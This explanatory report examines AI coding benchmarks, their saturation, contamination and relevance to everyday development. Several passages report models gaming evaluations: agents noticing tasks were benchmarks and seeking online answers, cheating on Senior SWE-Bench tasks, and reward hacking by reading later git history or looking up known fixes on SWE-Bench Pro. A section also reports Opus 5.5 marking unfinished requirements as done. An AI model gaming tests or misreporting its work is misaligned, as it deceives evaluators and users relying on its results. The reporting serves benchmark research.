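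In February 2026 OpenAI observed that progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed to six points in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from faulty tasks. Fable 5 scored 95.0%, compared with the roughly 85% that this pace would have predicted by June.

Scores on two benchmarks outside coding rose at a similar speed. On Humanity's Last Exam, which kept only questions that models had failed, the best score was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, contains the research-level ones. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved 13% of them in one run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 83% of 41 problems in a corrected version, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).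 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the model in its title.

### What a forecaster can do with a zero

A score of zero on a fair benchmark means the benchmark has plenty of headroom. The score doesn't show how long the headroom will last, because that depends on how fast models improve at the tasks.

Benchmark scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits two kinds of S-shaped curve and a straight line to the best scores on 14 benchmarks, using results from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The simplest S-shaped curve is

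score = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where t is the date, m is the date on which the score reaches 50%, and r sets how steeply it rises. On this curve the odds of success, or score / (1 − score), grow by the same factor every month.

A score of zero on 200 tasks is compatible with any true success rate up to about 1.5%. Starting from 1.5%, the odds of success have to grow about 66-fold for the score to reach 50%. That takes six months if the odds double every month or three years if they double every six months, and the zero is equally consistent with both forecasts.

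The first few successes don't establish the pace of progress either. Fable 5's 2.0% in June came from only four programs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Fable 5.1 scored 7.0% twelve weeks later. If the true June rate was 5%, the odds of success grew by a factor of 1.4 in that time, and at that pace the score would reach 50% about 20 months after September. If it was 0.5%, the odds grew 15-fold, and the score would reach 50% in less than three months. Accounting for uncertainty in the September score would widen this range further.

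By November the forecast was better. The score had risen from 2.0% in June to 19%, which is about an 11-fold increase in the odds. If the odds kept growing at that pace, the score would reach 80% in about May 2027. Yang predicted something similar shortly after the launch, when he told Snorkel AI that 80% might take a year or a year and a half.

The agreement is encouraging, but the curve assumes that the remaining programs get harder at a steady rate, which Yang doubts. He expects models to rebuild focused tools such as ripgrep first, and he is unsure about the last fifth of the tasks, since programs like FFmpeg are "a different league". The November score may also come from a different set-up than Vals AI's two scores.

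A benchmark that starts slightly above zero is more useful for measuring a trend than one that starts at zero. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends an initial score between 0.1% and 10% for frontier models. The lower end of that range makes sense only for very large benchmarks, because 0.1% of 200 tasks is a fifth of a task. At 5%, a 200-task benchmark would start with ten tasks solved and 190 left to track progress.

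### The almost-resolved rate moved first

Every resolved program also counts as almost resolved, so the almost-resolved rate is always at least as high as the resolved rate. On ProgramBench, it also rose much earlier. Within a week of launch, the highest number of almost-resolved programs went from six to 27, while the number of resolved programs went from zero to one. By October, the best almost-resolved rate was 70.5%, or 141 programs.

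In May, a forecaster could reasonably have expected the resolved rate to rise soon, because 27 programs were within 5% of a perfect score. The size of the rise was harder to predict. GPT-5.5 had resolved one program for every 27 it had almost resolved. At that ratio, the 141 almost-resolved programs in October would have meant about five resolved ones, but a month later the best model had resolved 38.

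The ratio changed because, on a task with 770 tests, a submission counts as almost resolved whether it fails one test or 38. A model that reduces its failures from 30 to two has improved greatly, but neither rate changes until it passes every test.

Another method is to measure the delay between the two rates. The best almost-resolved rate was 13.5% in May, and the resolved rate passed that level sometime between September and November, about five months later. If the delay stays the same, the resolved rate would reach 70% around March 2027. But the forecaster couldn't have known the delay in May, and a single observed delay only weakly supports another forecast. The last few tests may take longer on larger programs, as they did on gotree.

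The number of failed tests in each submission would give a better forecast than either the resolved rate or the almost-resolved rate. Ten programs that each fail one or two tests suggest that several successes are close, while ten that each fail 30 don't. ProgramBench's website recommends its plot of the full results for a detailed comparison of models. The team regards the almost-resolved rate as a temporary aid until the resolved rate can distinguish between all the models.

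### How long a benchmark lasts

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later. By September 2026, Vals AI had stopped running new models on it. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, ten months after its release, because of faulty tasks and not because models had solved them all.

Researchers don't agree on when a benchmark is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) lists three possible criteria: near-human performance, a fixed ceiling, or scores too close to separate the best models statistically. It uses the third in a study of 60 benchmarks. It also notes that saturation can be good news, because if the benchmark is valid, models can do the task it represents.

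By that criterion, SWE-bench Verified is saturated for the best models. The top three in Vals AI's results scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. First and third place differ by only four tasks, about as much as a score that high typically varies by chance. The benchmark still separates weaker models, since the 88 results go down to 7.8%. It is also useful for comparing prices, since Claude Opus 5, in first place, cost $1.29 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in second, cost $0.10.

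*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time to measure how well a benchmark separates them, and calls the benchmark saturated when this standard deviation approaches zero. But the standard deviation of ProgramBench's resolved rate was also zero at launch, when all nine models scored zero. Interpreting the measure therefore requires the average score, which shows whether the tasks are too easy or too hard.

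### Difficulty tiers

A benchmark lasts longer if it contains tasks of varied difficulty, and separate scores for each level can show progress that the total hides. Vals AI divides SWE-bench Verified by the time that annotators thought a person would need:

| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 69.0% |
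| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 75% | 43% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 79% | 64% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 97.0% |

The total score rose by less than four points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and the score on the shortest tasks didn't change. The score on tasks of one to four hours rose by 21 points. About half of the extra successes came from that group, which makes up only 8% of the benchmark.

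The disadvantage is that the hardest tier is often the smallest. With 42 tasks, each success adds 2.4 points to the score, so Opus 5 scored slightly lower than Fable 5 in that column because it solved one fewer task. The benchmark has only three tasks of more than four hours, too few for a useful percentage.

### Fresh tasks and private tasks

A benchmark can also replace its tasks regularly, so that models can't have seen the solutions in training. SWE-rebench collects recent fixes from GitHub. Its January 2026 edition used 48 tasks from the previous month, according to AI-Radar (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code came first with 52.9%, and GPT-5.2 at medium effort scored 51.0%.

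The same Opus model scored 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but the gap doesn't measure how much it had memorized, since the new tasks may have been harder. Likewise, if a model scores 53% one month and its successor scores 58% the next, the second set of tasks may have been easier. In a set as small as 48 tasks, the choice of tasks alone can also move a score by about seven points.

Private tasks don't need to be replaced constantly, as long as they stay private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, at the time of the GPT-5 Pro test, had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, including five of those 20. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the problems OpenAI had access to. The sample is small, but nothing in it suggests that OpenAI's access raised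 the score.

Keeping a benchmark's problems secret makes their faults harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Researchers had long been citing scores on these problems. If the problems had been public, some mathematicians who tried them would probably have reported the errors earlier.

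### New versions and how to link them

When a benchmark accumulates faults or scores get too high, its builders can release a new version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to R&D World, and 34.6% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, according to Snorkel AI, so the new version left much more room for improvement. But readers can't tell from the 34.6% alone whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better than a model that scored 80% on the old version.

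One solution is to keep some tasks in both versions. Suppose a new 200-task version keeps 50 old tasks and adds 150 harder ones. An older model solved 80% of the 50 shared tasks. A newer model solves 90% of them and 30% of the new ones, for a total of 45%. The shared tasks show an improvement, which someone comparing only the totals could mistake for a decline.

Researchers can extend this to whole scales with item response theory. They estimate the difficulty of the shared tasks separately in each version, then shift one scale until those estimates match on average. Abilities measured on either version are then on the same scale. The link depends on results from the shared tasks, though, and in the example the improvement is only five tasks out of 50. The shared tasks are also the oldest, so newer models are more likely to have been trained on their solutions.

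The other solution is to run the same models on both versions. Epoch AI did this when it released version 2 of FrontierMath in June 2026. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), and kept the old version available. The 203 unchanged problems could also be used to compare scores across the two versions. Epoch AI then tested some notable older models on the new version. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of social media posts, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. Part of the rise in FrontierMath scores since GPT-5 Pro therefore comes from better problems and answers.

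Rerunning old models costs money and becomes impossible once their developers withdraw them. Models with downloadable weights are safer for this purpose because anyone can keep a copy.

Some benchmarks avoid a ceiling. Yang's earlier project CodeClash has models write programs that compete against each other, and he told Snorkel AI that it handles saturation better for this reason. A model can always improve by beating the current best. However, a win rate depends on the opponents, so a model can fall in the ranking without getting worse, and the win rate doesn't show which jobs the model can do.

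### The Senior SWE-Bench refresh

Snorkel AI's update of Senior SWE-Bench, three weeks after Fable 5 took first place, shows how much revising a benchmark can change scores even when the models stay the same.

In 49% of Fable 5's attempts, Ehrenberg found signs that the model had identified the task as part of a benchmark, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for GPT-5.5. In one attempt, Fable 5 identified the task as a possible match for a change in the real project, then checked whether it could go online to look at that change. Snorkel AI restricted internet access to a list of approved sites. It also left 12 of the 100 tasks out of the default ranking because an agent had successfully cheated on each of them.

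Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, then announced several changes at once:

- Each model attempts every task three times, so the results also show how many tasks it solves at least once and how many it solves every time.
- Two language models grade the code and their scores are averaged, where previously there was one judge. The pair agrees with itself more often when it grades the same code again, and lowers scores by about 4% on average.
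- The ranking covers 95 tasks instead of 88, since with three attempts there is more often one without cheating.
- The best models run at every effort setting.

The Aggregate Digest recorded GPT-5.6 Sol's score before the refresh, so four models have tasteful solve rates (for code that both works and is well written) from both versions:

| Model | Tasteful solve rate, early July | Tasteful solve rate, 30 July | Change in points |
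|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.1% | 34.7% | +5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.0% | 30.5% | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4% | 34.7% | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.9% | 29.5% | +13.6 |

All four scores rose, even though the new judges are stricter. GPT-5.6 Sol moved from just behind Opus 4.8 to four points ahead of it, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 shrank from 13 points to five. Different effort settings could explain some of this, since the new ranking uses GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort. The larger set of tasks and chance also contribute. Snorkel AI would have to change one condition at a time to separate these causes.

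Researchers can't use the four models' results to convert reliably between the versions either, because the increases range from 5.5 to 13.6 points. An older model that scored 20% before the refresh might score anywhere from 25% to 34% after it. Snorkel AI keeps the old results in an archive and recommends using only the new ones.

Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 33 of the 95 tasks (34.7%), but only 13 tasks were solved by all three. Together they solved 55. The models may still differ in ability, since chance can move a score on 95 tasks by about five percentage points. Snorkel AI's later ranking adds Fable 5.1, also at 34.7%.

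### Training towards a benchmark

AI developers try to raise their scores on the benchmarks that customers and journalists watch. Yang wants this, and told Snorkel AI that a rigorous benchmark lets people "come together and hill-climb", meaning raise the score step by step. How well a higher score reflects programming ability depends on what the model has learned.

Learning the answers to particular tasks does little to help a model with others. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of another task when given only its ID.

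This casts doubt on the final part of the rise in SWE-bench Verified scores. To reach 97.0%, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had judged seriously defective, compared with at least 20 for Opus 4.7. Because those passes may reflect good guesses, the rise from about 84% (the share of tasks outside that group) to 97% is weak evidence of better programming.

Training can also reward shortcuts. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run at the AI company Poolside in which a model's SWE-Bench Pro score rose 20% over one weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the gain didn't appear on other benchmarks. The tasks' environments still contained the projects' change history, including later code.

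Released models use the same kind of shortcut. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus 4.8 at maximum effort had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. Its score dropped sharply when Jain's team at Cursor, a coding tool company, sealed the history and restricted internet access. One of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points on a corrected version of the benchmark, according to *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026). Part of the rise in SWE-Bench Pro scores from 23.3% to 80.3% may therefore reflect better searching for existing answers. Repaired tests can also raise scores, so a change in score between versions may combine two opposite effects.

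Practice on similar tasks, by contrast, can teach a real skill. A model that has rebuilt thousands of other programs may learn to try odd inputs and to compare its version with the original before submitting. The ProgramGym team trained a small model on such tasks, which raised the share of ProgramBench tests it passed by about eight percentage points. Such a rise is good evidence that models have become better at rebuilding programs, but weaker evidence that they have improved at other programming, such as deciding what a program should do.

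Shortcuts are less likely to explain ProgramBench's rise to 19% than SWE-Bench Pro's rise, because ProgramBench's agents work offline and can't read the original program's file. Models could still be recalling the programs' source code from training, but according to ProgramBench's website, the models that scored zero at launch had certainly seen that code too. For memory to explain the rise, later models would have to remember the code better, perhaps because their developers trained more intensively on these 200 programs after the benchmark came out.

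Researchers could test this by running the same models on similar programs that weren't in the benchmark, such as the 50 in ProgramBench Vetted. If a new model improved far more on the original 200 than on the others, its developer had probably trained it on the originals or on something very close to them. The ProgramBench team says it is monitoring memorization and might change the conditions if it becomes a problem. The team would then need to rerun some older models under the new conditions so that scores from before and after the change could be compared.

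## What a near-zero score says about everyday usefulness

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that by April 2026 labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model released during the study, rebuilt none of the 200 programs in ProgramBench, which came out in May 2026.

A developer could argue that a near-zero score has little to do with everyday usefulness because developers rarely need a whole program rebuilt, and most of the benefit of AI tools comes from smaller tasks. They could also argue that the scoring ignores the value of unfinished work, and that developers steer an agent in everyday use, while in the benchmark it works alone.

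### One model on two benchmarks

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tests models on 21 small tasks in Writebook, an application built with Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework. Each model attempts each task three times, and hidden checks test the result. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. The median run took 5.4 minutes, and the average cost was about $1.19. In the same month, Vals AI reported that the model had fully rebuilt 14 of ProgramBench's 200 programs (7.0%).

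Differences in reasoning effort can't explain the gap. Vals AI ran ProgramBench at each model's maximum setting, which should have raised the scores, while Kryukov and Petrov used the default.

A better model also improved the two benchmark scores by very different amounts. Fable 5 rebuilt four ProgramBench programs and succeeded in 57 of the 63 Rails runs. Its successor, Fable 5.1, rebuilt more than three times as many programs but succeeded in only one more Rails run. A Rails developer who switched would have noticed the lower price first, since the bill for all 63 runs fell from $146 to $75.

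The Rails score overstates everyday success because the tasks are small and self-contained, and each is best solved with one particular Rails feature. Kryukov and Petrov are preparing larger, more realistic tasks because the best models already solve nearly all the current ones.

A ProgramBench score near zero doesn't show that a model is useful, either. GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored zero at launch, although GPT-5 mini passed less than a third as many tests. If all four premises hold, they show only that the zero is poor evidence about everyday work, so a buyer still needs other evidence that the model is good at that work.

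### What developers ask agents to do

The best public record of everyday use is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, with more than 229,000 requests. The sessions come from open-source developers who had installed a session-logging tool.

Understanding existing code was the most common specific purpose, at 18.2% of requests. Work with git made up 12.6%, and writing new code and debugging made up 12.1% each. Nearly a third of requests fitted none of the categories. In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all the code that went into the project, and the agent only helped with jobs such as explaining code or finding bugs.

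In Claude Code, the agent typically worked for about 20 seconds before the developer's next turn, and only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. A ProgramBench agent may work for six hours without human input. By April 2026, the median pull request at He and colleagues' company had 61 lines. The median program in ProgramBench is about 140 times as long.

These figures support the premise that developers rarely ask for a whole program. But people may avoid such requests because they expect the agent to fail, and their habits are changing quickly. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent writes at least 99% of the code the developer keeps. Such sessions rose from less than a fifth of the total in February 2026 to more than half in recent months. The developers in the collection were early adopters who agreed to share their logs, so their habits may not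 be typical.

A rare task can also test a skill that developers use often. To rebuild gron, an agent has to try unusual inputs to find out what the program does. Developers do much the same with old, undocumented parts of a system, though they can usually read the source code as well. An agent that explores too little on ProgramBench may also give poor answers to questions about existing code, the most common request in the collection.

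### What an unfinished result is worth

In Baumann and colleagues' data on everyday work, 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' projects. The developers deleted about 30%, and they or the agent rewrote most of the rest. Yet most sessions seem to have gone well. A language model that read the transcripts rated 87.5% of them at 50 or higher on a scale of 0 to 100, and human annotators gave similar ratings to a sample of 100 transcripts.

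Many of these agents would have scored zero for their first versions on a benchmark that requires every test to pass. At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 passed about half of ProgramBench's tests on average, which the resolved rate does not reflect. For a developer building a new tool, a program that handles half the cases could be a good start.

How useful partly working code is as a start depends on whether the developer can tell which parts work. Stripe, a payments company, tests coding agents on connecting software to its payment system. In *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, Faisal (2026) reports that the average score on this test was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. A shop owner can't use a payment system that only partly works. If one of the failed checks covers refunds, a developer has to find the fault before a customer does, and that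 could take longer than writing the refund code.

Unfinished work is therefore valuable when its faults are easy to see and separate from the rest, as when an agent builds nine pages of a website correctly and leaves the tenth blank. It can be worse than nothing if the developer has to read thousands of unfamiliar lines to find one wrong assumption.

### An agent with a developer beside it

In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of requests. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. On ProgramBench, no user corrects the agent, so a misunderstanding in the first hour can affect the whole program.

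On *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, agents got less than 30% of the way through most tasks. Letting them correct their own work helped slightly, but a plan from a person or guidance along the way helped far more.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents chains of 20 requests on the same project. At the end of a chain, the models passed the tests for the last request 84% to 94% of the time. But in 29% to 55% of the chains, an earlier feature or part of the original project no longer worked. The agents had tested what they wrote, which wasn't always what the user had asked for. A developer who tried the earlier features after every few requests could have found many of these faults while they were still easy to trace.

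Hard tasks can remain hard even when a user supervises the agent, though. In *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), agents work with simulated users who have their own preferences, and an attempt passes only if the code works and suits that user. The best model, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, passed 48 of 100 tasks. The tasks came from several older benchmarks, and the best result was 80.8% on those from SWE-Bench Pro but 17.4%, or four of 23, on those from Terminal-Bench 3. The benchmark counts errors in the evaluation as failures, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

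Steering an agent also takes time and skill. Someone who can't read the code can report that a button doesn't work, but won't notice that the program stores passwords unprotected. An agent working for such a user gets almost as little supervision as it does on ProgramBench.

### Output when agents do the smaller jobs

If most of the value lies in smaller tasks, developers' output should have risen even while models scored zero on ProgramBench. Output rose at the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025 its technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

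AI probably caused only part of that rise. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and accounted for other trends by looking at coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. But the tools weren't randomly assigned, and two other methods gave smaller effects that could be due to chance.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of new features and bug fixes also rose faster than the total. But adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, where the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. A developer who maintains a fifteen-year-old system may therefore see much less benefit.

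The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and the extra output meant each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes the company reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but some faults take longer than a few months to surface.

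More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched developers on GitHub who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Their data cover more than 100,000 people. The table shows how much output rose among developers who used autocomplete, an interactive agent and an agent that works on its own:

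| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to a queue that faster coding creates at the next step, where people still have to review the changes, decide what to include and prepare the release. They also found that the number of new apps rose in four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, but total use in the first three months after launch did not. The new apps may be worse, or users may take time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of everyday programming.

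This is a problem for the premise about smaller tasks. Agents clearly help people write code, but releases, which are closer to what customers pay for, rose by only 30%. An agent that could finish a whole program alone might remove some of the human steps that now cause delays. Finishing one program could be worth more than hundreds of small fixes, even if developers rarely need an agent to do it.

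### METR's trials with people

Randomised trials would measure usefulness more directly, but they have become hard to run. METR ran the early 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about a fifth, and it started a larger one that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the larger trial's results are unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who expected the most help were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't accurately time developers who ran several agents at once.

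The refusals suggest that developers valued the tools, even though in early 2026 no model could yet rebuild a ProgramBench program. This is weaker evidence than a measured speed-up, because people can be wrong about how much a tool helps them.

A newer trial avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

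These two models had nearly the same resolved rate on ProgramBench, but they differed greatly in how much they helped people with this task. The trial was a small pilot with only one task, where people can time any change within minutes, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary development.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic withheld much of the most relevant evidence. Few companies resemble Anthropic, so the result matters less to an ordinary developer than He and colleagues' study does.

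### Low scores on realistic work

The best objection to the argument is that agents also score poorly on tasks much closer to a developer's job. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments in which an agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. The agent receives a short handover note and has to find out the rest from colleagues, documents and old messages.

KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), an article on a German technology site, gives the results for the three best of the 11 models:

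| Model | Tests of the new work passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Missing information explained only some of the failures. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed about 79% of the tests but still completed only eight assignments. Opus 5.5 usually asked the right colleague, but in 153 of the 450 cases where the colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Over half of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement involved one the agent already knew about.

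Opus 5.5 also reported work as finished when it wasn't. Of the 826 requirements it marked as done, almost a third (255) failed their tests.

These are realistic kinds of assignments, but they are large. A reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines in 60 files on average, about 50 times as many lines as the median pull request in He and colleagues' study. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes, which lowers the score here too. A language model plays the agent's colleagues, and real colleagues might behave differently. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which also simulates a workplace, the model playing a colleague is told not to do the agent's whole task for it, though a helpful real colleague sometimes would.

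Agents do no better when they take over a project already under way. GPT-6 Astra fully delivered four of the 37 requests in *Take It From Here* (2026), and the average across six combinations of model and harness was about 5%. Giving the agents only the parts of the project's history that seemed relevant lowered the average to 2.7%.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes another benchmark, with ten tasks from real companies' private codebases, so agents can't have seen the solutions online. Each of eight models attempted every task eight times. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%.

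In one task, a company's billing software has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on its platform set their own tax rate, others need an outside service to look up the rate for each buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. If the outside service rejects an address, the software must report the problem but still issue the invoice. An agent can get most of this right and still charge tax to an exempt customer.

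Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92% of its runs on the Rails tasks and 38.8% of its runs on the ten tasks Specific Labs picked. Both sets of tasks are ordinary professional work, so no single number describes the model's usefulness in daily programming. The 38.8% is also rough, because each of the ten tasks accounts for ten percentage points and Specific Labs chose demanding ones.

Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, which includes research and analysis as well as code, and none met the standard for employees. Hong graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also rated their own work above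 better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have solved the problem.

Some results on whole jobs are much higher. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour working days at different companies, each with 15 simulated colleagues. An agent passes a day only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. Most of this is office work rather than programming, but it shows that one of the best models can keep track of many duties and colleagues for a full day.

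### Delegating a job and getting help with it

The low scores matter most to someone who wants to delegate a whole job to an agent and use the result without checking it closely. A developer who uses an agent for assistance still reads what it produces and decides what to do next.

SWE-CoWork measures delegation, so the attempt is over when the agent submits its work, even if only 63% of the tests pass. At a real company, a colleague who found a missing feature would send the work back for another attempt. In the billing task, the agent still saves part of a day's work if a developer spots the wrongly taxed customer during review, but if nobody checks, the company sends out wrong invoices.

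Low scores on realistic work also weaken the case for assistance, though less than they weaken the case for delegation. If a third of the requirements that an agent reports as finished don't work, the developer has to test all of them. When a request is vague, an agent that rarely asks questions leaves the developer to discover each misunderstanding afterwards.

### Working code that a maintainer would reject

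High scores can mislead a user too. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

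The adjustment matters because people disagree about code. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores.

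Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the change passed the tests but broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

The agents had no chance to respond to the reviews, and METR thinks better instructions or feedback could have fixed many of the problems. The study's newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the numbers are out of date. But the gap has not closed, since more than a third of Fable 5's working solutions on Senior SWE-Bench in July 2026 fell short on quality. Even on the small Rails tasks, eight of Fable 5.1's 63 runs included its own replacement for a function that Rails already provides. Such code can pass every check but gives the team more to maintain.

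Ordinary tests also often miss security problems. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on the projects in their collection before and after each change. Vibe-coded changes added 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when the developer and the agent both wrote code and 0.12 when the developer wrote all of it. The agent may not have caused the whole difference, since people may use vibe coding for different kinds of software. But the lower figure for shared work suggests that a developer's involvement helps.

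### When a low score should change a decision

A simple calculation shows how high a success rate has to be. Suppose a job takes a developer T hours by hand. Instructing the agent and checking its result takes r hours, and the result is good with probability p. If it isn't, the developer does the whole job by hand, so

expected time with the agent = r + (1 − p) × T

An agent saves time on average if its success rate is higher than the time spent describing the task and checking the result, divided by the time the task would take by hand. For a one-hour fix that takes ten minutes to describe and check, the agent must succeed more than 17% of the time. For a two-week, 80-hour job that takes eight hours to check, the threshold is 10%. GPT-6 Astra's 8% on SWE-CoWork would fall just short of that.

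The formula gives no value to a failed attempt. If a failed attempt still gets a quarter of the 80-hour job done, the expected time at an 8% success rate is about 63 hours, so the agent is worth trying after all. The share of tests passed can therefore matter more to a developer than the resolved rate.

The threshold is much higher when nobody checks the model's work. If an undetected failure takes L hours to trace and repair, delegating the job saves time only when p is greater than 1 − T/L. If a one-hour job has failures that take ten hours to repair, p must be above 90%. Fable 5.1's 92% on the Rails tasks would barely be enough, and its 38.8% on Real-SWE would be far too low. A company that delegated its billing code to the model without review would probably lose money.

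A low score should matter to a user in a few situations, such as when the job closely resembles the benchmark. A company that has lost the source code of an old program and needs an exact replacement faces the same task as an agent on ProgramBench. If the best model rebuilds a fifth of such programs, the company should plan for a developer to finish the work, and should look at the results for programs of similar size and type.

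A near-zero score also matters when checking the agent's work takes nearly as much effort as doing the job, or when the user doesn't know enough to check it. Someone who can't program and wants a complete booking system needs an agent that can finish it, so low scores on building whole applications are a good reason to hire a developer or choose an existing product.

A low score can also help a user choose between models if another model scores clearly higher in the same harness with the same budget.

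In most other cases, a user can learn more from a small trial. A team could take 20 recently finished jobs, give the agent the original requests, and record how many results its reviewers would accept and how long the corrections take. With 20 jobs, chance alone can move the success rate by about 11 percentage points, but the trial is still precise enough to distinguish an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time. The team should repeat the trial when it considers a new model.
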